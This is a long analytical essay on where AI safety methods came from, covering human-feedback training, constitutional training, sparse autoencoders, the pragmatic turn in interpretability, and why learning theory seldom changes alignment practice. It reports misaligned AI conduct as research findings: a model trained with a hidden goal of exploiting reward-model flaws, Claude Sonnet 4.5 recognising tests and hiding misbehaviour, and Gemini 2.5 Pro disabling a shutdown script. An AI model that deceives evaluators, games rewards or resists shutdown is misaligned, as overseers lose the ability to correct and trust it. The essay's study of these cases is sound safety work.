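Reinforcement learning from human feedback began with a practical difficulty. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could easily write a reward function, and they cited concerns about misaligned AI as one reason to try. They showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained a reward model to predict the answers:

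probability of preferring A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score. If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. OpenAI later applied the method to language models because making them larger did not reliably make them better at following instructions. In 2022, its raters preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

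The formula is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The method therefore draws on mathematics, but not on theory about how neural networks learn.

Anthropic developed constitutional training in 2022 because using human feedback to train for harmlessness required tens of thousands of human judgements and produced an assistant that often evaded difficult questions. Yuntao Bai and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles. The model then compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and these comparisons replaced human ratings of harmlessness. The team chose its 16 principles by trial and error.

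Alignment audits came from the worry that a model might behave well in tests while pursuing some other goal. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have the hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in reward models, and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using interpretability, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the weights or the training data. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises this exercise but points out that the teams' data included some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the task amounted to a sophisticated text search. An auditor of a real model might have no such documents to find.

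Other methods read or change a model's internal activity. A linear probe is a linear classifier applied to that activity. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed probes in 2016 to find out what information each layer of a network contained. Google DeepMind reported in early 2026 that it had deployed probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models.

A related method rescued an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour at all, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's activity on two prompts, one typical of a test and one typical of real use:

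steering vector = activity on the test prompt − activity on the real-use prompt

When the team subtracted this vector from the model's activity during the alignment tests, the model misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. Google DeepMind notes that the vector might have carried some concept related to misalignment and so caused the misbehaviour itself, but doubts it did. The case is much clearer evidence of influence on procedures than anything from research on induction heads, grokking or singular learning theory.

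### Superposition, from toy models to frontier models

Credit for sparse autoencoders is harder to assign, because all three kinds of research contributed to them. The problem came from interpretability, where researchers had found that many units in trained networks respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what a unit represents. Superposition was one proposed explanation, and in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out to show that it happens. They also had a safety motive. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that none of them would lead it to deceive people deliberately.

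In the simplest example in "Toy Models of Superposition", a network must store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. If the features are usually active, the network stores only the two most important. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, the network stores all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart, so each active feature also produces a partial signal for its neighbours. The network removes small errors by adding a constant to each recovered value and replacing negative results with zero.

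Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and call the corners A to E in order. With the arrows' length and the constant set so that a single active feature comes out correctly, the readings are:

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A and C are both active, the network's output shows neither of them and instead shows B, which is absent. Such collisions are tolerable only if they are rare. Two or more features are active together in about 8% of cases if each is absent 90% of the time, but in 81% of cases if each is absent half the time. Elhage and colleagues warn that overlap could also mislead an auditor who looks for manipulation by comparing a model's activity with known examples of deception, because unrelated features may have similar directions.

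The idea that a few dimensions can hold many rarely active features was not new. Compressed sensing, a branch of applied mathematics, had established when someone can recover a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements. If at most k of n numbers are non-zero, the required number of measurements grows in proportion to

k log(n/k)

For 10,000 features with 10 active at once, this is about 69, leaving out a constant factor. Elhage and colleagues used such results to put an upper bound on how much superposition their toy networks could contain. They also described recovering the features of an ordinary trained model as a fairly standard problem in sparse coding. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field had made sparse coding well known in 1996 by using it to break natural images into patterns resembling those that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

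A sparse autoencoder applies this idea to a model's activity a. It calculates the strengths f of a large number of components, then tries to rebuild a by adding up the components' directions D in those proportions. Training minimises

(size of a − Df)² + λ × (sum of the strengths f)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises having many components switched on at once. In 2023, Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal text. The next year, it extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million components on GPT-4.

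### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Making the method work on models of that size was a considerable achievement, but doubts about its value soon followed. Sparse autoencoders do not reconstruct a model's activity exactly, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that the remaining error will disappear. Larger autoencoders find concepts that smaller ones missed, so the error contains real information. An auditor who checked every feature could therefore still miss an important concept.

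The list of features also depends on the autoencoder's size and random starting weights. A feature for scientists in a small autoencoder may split into separate features for Einstein and Turing in a larger one. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that, in one case, autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights shared only about 30% of their features. This is a serious problem for the original hope of listing every feature in a model.

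Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had predicted that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. For example, researchers used them to find that a model has internal signals for whether it can recall facts about a person or thing, and that changing these signals could make it invent answers or refuse easy questions.

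### Three claims to one method

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) presents this history as a success for theory. AI safety researchers had a hypothesis about how networks represent features, imported ideas from compressed sensing, tested the hypothesis in a toy model and turned it into a practical tool. Greenspan and colleagues hope to do the same with renormalisation, a framework physicists use to describe systems at different scales, so they have a stake in this reading. It is reasonable if "theory" includes a well-posed hypothesis supported by mathematics from another field.

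Experimenters can answer that the main findings came from training small networks and looking at the results. These findings include the pentagon and the sharp boundary between conditions in which a network gives a feature its own direction and conditions in which it makes features overlap. The toy models also implied that rarer features should overlap more. This fits the observation that later layers of one image classifier, which detect more specific and so presumably rarer things, have more units with mixed meanings. Elhage and colleagues only partly solved even the smallest case, two features in one dimension, with a formula.

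Interpretability researchers raised the problem of superposition, gave the safety reason for studying it, and made up most of the people working on it. Much of the mathematics specific to superposition in neural networks came later. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) lists several such results, including an analysis by Lecomte and colleagues showing that chance alignments early in training can lead one unit to represent several features even when the network has room to keep them separate.

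Deep learning theory, strictly defined, has a weak claim to the credit. Compressed sensing explains when sparse signals can be recovered, but not why gradient descent would store them in a recoverable form. Interpretability and experiment deserve most of the credit for bringing the idea to neural networks, and applied mathematics deserves much of the credit for the technique.

Chan claims in *Quick Paper Review* that the toy models have outdone all of deep learning theory, citing the use of sparse autoencoders in production. He adds that the productive part was not the mathematically heavy work on how networks compute with overlapping features. His claim is plausible, mainly because the theory has so few practical uses in safety. But the use of autoencoders in production doesn't establish how much they help. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, they did no better than a vector made from a single pair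 of prompts.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for a complete explanation of how networks work and would concentrate on safety problems it could already study in current models. One reason was that recent models show behaviour, such as evaluation awareness and reward hacking, that earlier ones did not. The team was also disappointed with progress towards full explanations, including its own. For instance, when researchers remove one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the removed part did.

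In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says he learned little from the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity more accurately. Nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a better score would make possible. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable problems on current models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail.

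An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why the team likes this approach. The model was solving mathematics problems in an environment that would shut it down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its internal activity.

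Concern about interpretability's usefulness extends beyond one company. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability by whether it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research.

Leo Gao, who led the earlier study of reward overoptimization, replied within days. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), he compares testing behaviour to debugging a program with occasional print statements, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models. Developers who know why an alignment method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

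Gao compares circuits to show progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model decides which of two names should come next in a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units, but it does this by training new models designed to be simple inside, not by explaining existing ones. Gao also acknowledges that every existing interpretability technique scores zero under the strictest tests devised so far.

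One commenter doubts that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it contains too much detail about the world for a person to hold in mind. A person could examine just the details relevant to one question, but would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Another commenter worries about the pragmatic methods, because developers who train or select models using a signal from inside them may favour models whose undesirable thoughts no longer produce the signal.

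*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* points out that fully understanding an AI might one day guarantee that it reports its beliefs honestly, but identifies no comparable benefit from the pragmatic approach. A comment on Google DeepMind's post argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries, so demanding results within ten years may discourage the most important work. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

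The pragmatists have the better record so far, but their methods depend on researchers still being able to learn a good deal from a model's behaviour or written reasoning. Gao's argument is strongest for models from which they can learn less this way and, like the case for learning mechanics, rests more on future need than on past results.

### Problems with assigning credit

The counterfactual test helps with some of these cases, but is unclear when several groups reach the same idea. Two teams, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and the other at Anthropic, published work on sparse autoencoders for language models within weeks of each other in 2023. If either team had not done the work, the field would have lost almost no time, so neither would get credit under a strict version of the test, although together they clearly made a difference.

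Someone would probably have built sparse autoencoders for language models without Anthropic's toy models of superposition, because researchers had already used similar methods. Sanjeev Arora, whose group later calculated exact kernels for infinitely wide networks, and his colleagues argued in 2016 that a word such as "tie" is represented by a sum of vectors for its different meanings. They supported this with a mathematical model of how text is produced, and used sparse coding to recover the meanings. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied similar methods to transformers. But when Lee Sharkey and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data in December 2022, they gave Anthropic's results on superposition as their motivation, which is good evidence that the toy models led people to act sooner.

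Citations can also obscure theory's contribution. Christiano's simulated robots learned using trust region policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how much an agent's behaviour can change in each step. Its inventors started from a mathematical guarantee that sufficiently cautious steps would not make the agent worse, then made approximations to get a practical method. OpenAI later trained its instruction-following language models with a simpler successor, which engineers can run from a software library without learning about the guarantee. Theory therefore helped shape human feedback training, though it was the theory of reinforcement learning, not of deep networks. Because of the approximations, the guarantee also doesn't fully explain why the practical method works.

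Definitions are the biggest obstacle to assigning credit, because people can choose ones that support the conclusion they want. When Potts defends interpretability against the charge that it has not improved AI, he counts informal, ad hoc analysis of how networks behave as part of the field. That definition would also cover the informal analysis of GPT-4o's flattery, yet he cites that episode as a safety problem that people solved without interpretability.

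Google DeepMind defines mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour. Steering Sonnet 4.5 falls outside this definition because its purpose was to control the model, even though interpretability researchers did it using skills from their field. Similar choices of definition affect who gets credit for induction heads, scaling laws and the idea of goal misgeneralization.

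The claim that deep learning theory did little to create the methods traced here holds up fairly well under several reasonable definitions of theory. Compressed sensing and the guarantee behind trust regions could count as theory, but neither explains how deep networks learn or generalize. The claim that interpretability deserves most of the credit for safety progress is less secure, because human feedback and constitutional training shape nearly everything a user of Claude sees, and their inventors developed both without looking inside a model.

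## Why theory rarely changes alignment practice

Deep learning theory did little to create the safety methods that developers use, and people disagree about why, offering at least seven explanations. Some of these suggest that patience or more funding would help, while others suggest that neither would. Nobody appears to have published a survey or citation study measuring how often theoretical results reach practice, so the best available way to test the explanations is to check how well each one fits known cases.

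### Averages and particular goals

Theorists mostly predict averages, such as a model's loss over a large body of text, but safety teams need to know whether a particular model has a bad goal, or what it will do in a rare situation. Simon and colleagues explicitly prioritize accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees.

A calculation shows how much an average can hide. Suppose one token in a million comes from a conversation in which someone asks for help with a weapon. A safe model gives the appropriate next token a probability of 90%, while a dangerous one gives it 0.1%. The dangerous model's average loss is higher by only

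(ln 0.9 − ln 0.001) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000068

A theory that predicted loss to within 0.01 would be a great achievement, but it would be about 1,500 times too coarse to tell these models apart.

If this mismatch is the main obstacle, even much better theory should help only with average quantities. Most of the results so far fit that prediction. μP and the derived scaling exponents concern loss, and the mathematics of reward overoptimization concerns the average quality of answers. The proof about minimax regret is an exception because it concerns the levels on which an agent does worst.

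Averages can be informative about safety if they cover the right cases. For example, a model's refusal rate on weapons requests is an average that safety teams would like to predict. To predict it, a theorist would need a mathematical description of those requests, which nobody has.

### Simplified data and the call for a theory of data

Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming simple data, such as inputs drawn at random from a bell curve. *Position* (2026), a paper about what machine learning research should value, describes a "transfer gap" that arises because theorists often rely on stylised models and limits that differ from frontier systems. In *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, Hoogland lists wrong assumptions and wrong limits among four faults of classical theory, though he later conceded that part of the sequence was outdated and too provocative. The infinite-width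 limit in kernel theory is one example, because it made the networks solvable but also removed feature learning.

Singular learning theory, Hoogland's preferred alternative, faces a similar objection. A commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* points out that its main formulas become accurate as the number of examples grows, whereas generalization means answering correctly after seeing relatively few. The commenter guesses that very large networks start to generalize while the terms the theory treats as minor still matter more than the main ones. A defender replies that such approximations often work well in physics outside their strict limits, and that only experiments can show when they do. The commenter admits that the objection isn't conclusive.

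The commenter on *Quick Paper Review* who said the important complexity is in the data drew a more constructive lesson, that researchers need a theory of data. The commenter observed that existing theory's successes are coarse. One concerns the size of the signals passing through a network. If each of 50 layers multiplies a signal by 0.9, only 0.5% of it reaches the end, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows 117-fold, so the factor has to stay close to 1. A brain has to meet a similar condition, or its activity would die out or turn into a seizure. But every working network meets this condition, so researchers can infer almost nothing from it about what any of them has learned.

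A theory of data would have to explain why some tasks are more alike than others. In the commenter's example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive this from the three tasks' loss functions alone. Safety teams face the same difficulty when they train a model to refuse one kind of request and want to know how else its behavior will change.

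The commenter's argument relies on the no-free-lunch theorems. If every possible set of answers is equally likely, no learner can beat chance on cases it has not seen. Ten unseen yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and any set of guesses averages five right across them. Learning works only because real data have structure. Chan insisted that the learner matters too, and also questioned whether an adequate explanation must exist at all, in the data or in the learner.

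Simon and colleagues think researchers need theories of both. They list a theory of natural data among their ten open problems, and ask whether a small set of statistics might determine what a model learns. Progress has been slow. The writer of *thoughts on learning mechanics*, who works in the field and likes the programme, has yet to find a satisfying theory of data. The closest candidate the essay offers is the single-index model, in which the right answer y depends on the input x only through one direction w:

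y = g(w · x)

The learner has to find w among many irrelevant directions, and the shape of g determines how hard this is. When the inputs follow a bell curve and a simple form of gradient descent uses each example once, learning a straight-line g takes roughly as many examples as there are input variables, leaving out constants and logarithms. Learning g(z) = z³ − 3z takes roughly the square of the number of variables. With 1,000 variables, that is about a million examples instead of about a thousand. The model captures one plausible property of real data, that only a few directions matter, but its inputs are still noise.

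There is good evidence that neglecting the data has held theory back. Cagnetta's team predicted scaling exponents successfully because it measured correlations in real text, but safety may need much more than correlations. In Betley's experiments on emergent misalignment, training on the same insecure code had very different effects depending on the user's stated reason for wanting it, yet most simple statistics would be nearly the same for the two datasets. To predict this result, a theory of data would have to represent what the user's explanation means.

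### Fast experiments and changing methods

Another view is that theorists are too slow. The mathematician Spencer Becker-Kahn argues in *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* that researchers make informal observations much faster than anyone can find correct statements and prove them. Mathematicians therefore tend to arrive late, adding rigour to a known result or building a narrow model of a known phenomenon. This is roughly what happened with induction heads.

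If theory is rarely used because experiments are faster and cheaper, it should be most useful where experiments are expensive. μP fits this explanation, because engineers cannot afford to try dozens of learning rates on a frontier model. The explanation also covers visible safety faults, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which safety teams fix through cheap experiments without theory. But it does not explain why theorists have supplied nothing that developers use to prevent irreversible catastrophes, where learning by trial and error is impossible and the demand for theory should be strongest.

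Resolution's founders dispute the claim that experiments are more worthwhile than theory. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which lines of research are promising. But they expect their theories and proofs to concern toy versions of the problem, so even a formal proof would still need some experimental checking.

Becker-Kahn adds that engineering practice changes quickly, which makes it hard to choose the right level of generality for a theory. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton says that theory has not caught up with even the deep learning of 2014.

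Lipton's date is evidence against rapid change as the main cause, since theorists have had years to study the methods of 2014. The optimizer Adam dates from that year, but Simon and colleagues' list of open problems still includes why it trains language models better than simpler methods do. They report that theorists understand the effect of the learning rate when each step uses the whole dataset, but have not fully extended this account to random batches or to adaptive methods such as Adam, both of which developers rely on. In this case the method is stable, but its realistic version is harder to analyse than the simplified one.

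A better explanation for theory's limited influence on post-training is that developers keep changing the rewards, the tasks and the tools a model can use. A theorist who could fully explain the pretraining loss would still not know what reinforcement learning does to the model afterwards.

### Incentives and access to models

Academic incentives may also lead theorists to work on the wrong things. Simon and colleagues say that conferences tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity, and they warn newcomers that following their advice may mean going against prevailing norms.

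*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) criticises researchers' choice of puzzles. Its examples include grokking, double descent (in which error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows) and the lottery ticket hypothesis (that a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task alone). The paper finds little evidence that these phenomena occur in practical applications, and objects to researchers inventing a separate explanation for each. It still considers them useful for refining broader theories. This use matters for safety because grokking showed that an ability can form before behaviour reveals it, a lesson that holds even if grokking is rare.

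Resolution's founders believe that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that urgent work on current systems draws people away from anything else. Outsiders who want to try other approaches may be unable to get the newest models without expensive security. Some months after calling for mathematical theory, Becker-Kahn said he had made little progress on it because the work was slow, too few experienced people were doing it, and there were few secure jobs.

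If these barriers are decisive, theorists who work closely with developers should have more influence than others. μP supports this, because Greg Yang developed it at Microsoft and tested it with co-authors from OpenAI. Timaeus provides a partial test for safety. Its researchers chose their theory to improve safety, so academic incentives can't explain why their tools haven't visibly changed procedures for deployed models. They lacked the money and access of a large company, but people with mathematical training have had both for years. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, co-founded Anthropic, yet his best-known contributions to safety planning came from measurement rather than theory, so access alone isn't enough for theory to change safety practice.

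### Slow sciences and hidden influence

Defenders of theory often answer that the field is young. Simon and colleagues point to flight, where trial and error came first and aerodynamic theory later helped engineers build better aircraft. Becker-Kahn compares the present stage to the early days of algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes. Its founders had to settle tedious points, for instance a definition of a triangle's boundary that takes account of the order of its corners. This work later gave mathematicians powerful ways to think about complicated spaces. On this view, we shouldn't expect early results about toy networks to look like results about deception.

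The comparison is reasonable, but a dead end would look the same at this stage. The claim that theory needs more time can be tested only if someone sets a date. The ten-year horizon that Simon and colleagues set for their open problems comes close. If most of those problems are still open in the late 2030s, it will be much harder to attribute theory's limited influence on practice to the field's youth.

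A different defence is that theory already has more influence than the record shows. The rules for setting a network's starting weights are a good example. A unit adds up n signals, each multiplied by a random weight. If the signals have a variance of 1 and the weights have a variance of v, the total has a variance of

n × v

Setting v to 1/n therefore keeps the signal the same size from layer to layer, though units that replace negative values with zero need about 2/n. Standard software includes rules of this kind, and engineers use them without citing anyone. Even specialists can lose track of the theory behind such rules. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Chan suspects he overlooked the tradition behind μP because two separate lines of research were both called "mean-field theory".

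Hidden influence on safety procedures is less likely, because developers publish long accounts of their safety tests and Resolution's founders knew of no success by an alignment theory non-profit at the frontier. Influence on beliefs is easier to miss. An evaluator may distrust a low error rate without remembering that the distrust began with a lecture on random labels. Interviews that traced each safety procedure to its origin could reveal such influences, but citation counts would miss some and wrongly suggest others.

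### How theory fares in engineering

Theory rarely guides ordinary deep learning engineering either. Besides μP, a generous list of its successes would include rules for initializing weights, rules linking batch size to learning rate, and a few optimizers that Simon and colleagues describe as theoretically motivated.

A theoretical flaw in a method can matter little to the engineers who use it, as the Adam optimizer shows. In 2018, Sashank Reddi and colleagues found a mistake in the original proof that Adam converges, and constructed a simple problem on which Adam fails. Suppose the gradient for a single weight repeats the pattern 3, −1, −1. The average is positive, so the weight should move down. Adam divides each gradient by an estimate of its recent size, and if that estimate depends mostly on the latest gradients, the division shrinks the 3 to about the size of the others. The two steps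 up then outweigh the one step down, and the weight settles at the worst value available. Reddi's team proposed a corrected version, but most engineers kept using Adam because it worked.

Engineering still has several theoretical results in everyday use, and safety has no clear case. This does not show that safety has a lower transfer rate, because far fewer theorists have worked on problems with a bearing on safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that one theory paper in 1,000 changes engineering practice, and that 200 theory papers have been relevant to safety. If the rate were the same in both fields, the chance of seeing no transfers to safety would be

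0.999^200 ≈ 82%

That chance would fall to 5% only after about 3,000 papers without a transfer. The record is therefore compatible with the same low rate in both fields.

There is still good reason to expect theory to change practice less often in safety than in the rest of deep learning. An engineer can try a new rule on a small model and soon see whether the loss falls. A safety team testing a rule for preventing hidden deception would have no comparable score, because a model that had learned to hide its deception better might pass the same tests as an honest one. Useful theory would therefore be harder to recognise in safety, even if theorists produced it just as often.

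### What money, time and automation could change

Several of these obstacles could in principle be removed. Funders can pay for computing and secure jobs, developers can share models, and the field will become less new with time. Resolution is an attempt to remove most of them at once.

Its founders put much of their hope in automation. They note that coding agents can now run experiments and that frontier models have begun to settle open problems in mathematics. But they also say that models are worse than the best researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving, and that work which depends on such judgement will contain mistakes that are very hard to catch. They are not confident that automation will work in time.

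Automation might also leave theory with no more influence on practice than before. AI systems that make proofs easier to produce also make experiments easier to run, so trial and error could keep its advantage. They could also help engineers change training methods faster, leaving theorists less time to analyse each method before it is replaced. Automation will favour theory mainly where the necessary experiments are dangerous or impossible, however cheap computing becomes.

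More resources might not help if the behaviour that matters has no short description. A model's goals may depend on a vast number of details in its training data, and a theory that included them all would be as hard to understand as the model. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* compares training a network, in many cases, to teaching a student rather than fitting a statistical model, and states a strong suspicion that no full theory of deep learning exists. A commenter on Becker-Kahn's essay suggests a less extreme possibility, that networks are about as predictable as ecosystems. Ecologists may foresee a migration but be unable to forecast the size of each population. If networks are similar, theorists could predict a model's loss and some broad tendencies, but not whether it would deceive someone in a particular situation.

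A forecasting contest could help show which kind of obstacle matters more. A developer would give a well-funded theory group, assisted by AI, all the training data for a planned model and as many small training runs as it wanted. For each of 40 new situations, the group would predict which of two behaviours the finished model would show, where both behaviours fit the training data equally well. A second group with the same resources would predict by extrapolating from small runs, without theory. Someone guessing at random would get 28 or more right less than 1% of the time.

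If the theorists clearly beat the experimenters, and did better in later contests as their resources grew, money, access and time would have been the main obstacles. If they predicted the loss accurately but never beat the experimenters on behaviour, more resources of the same kind would probably not help, because their theories would be leaving out what determines behaviour. If both groups did no better than chance, the developer should train the model again with a different random seed. If its behaviour changed, the behaviour would depend partly on the seed, and no theory could predict that part from the data and the training method alone.
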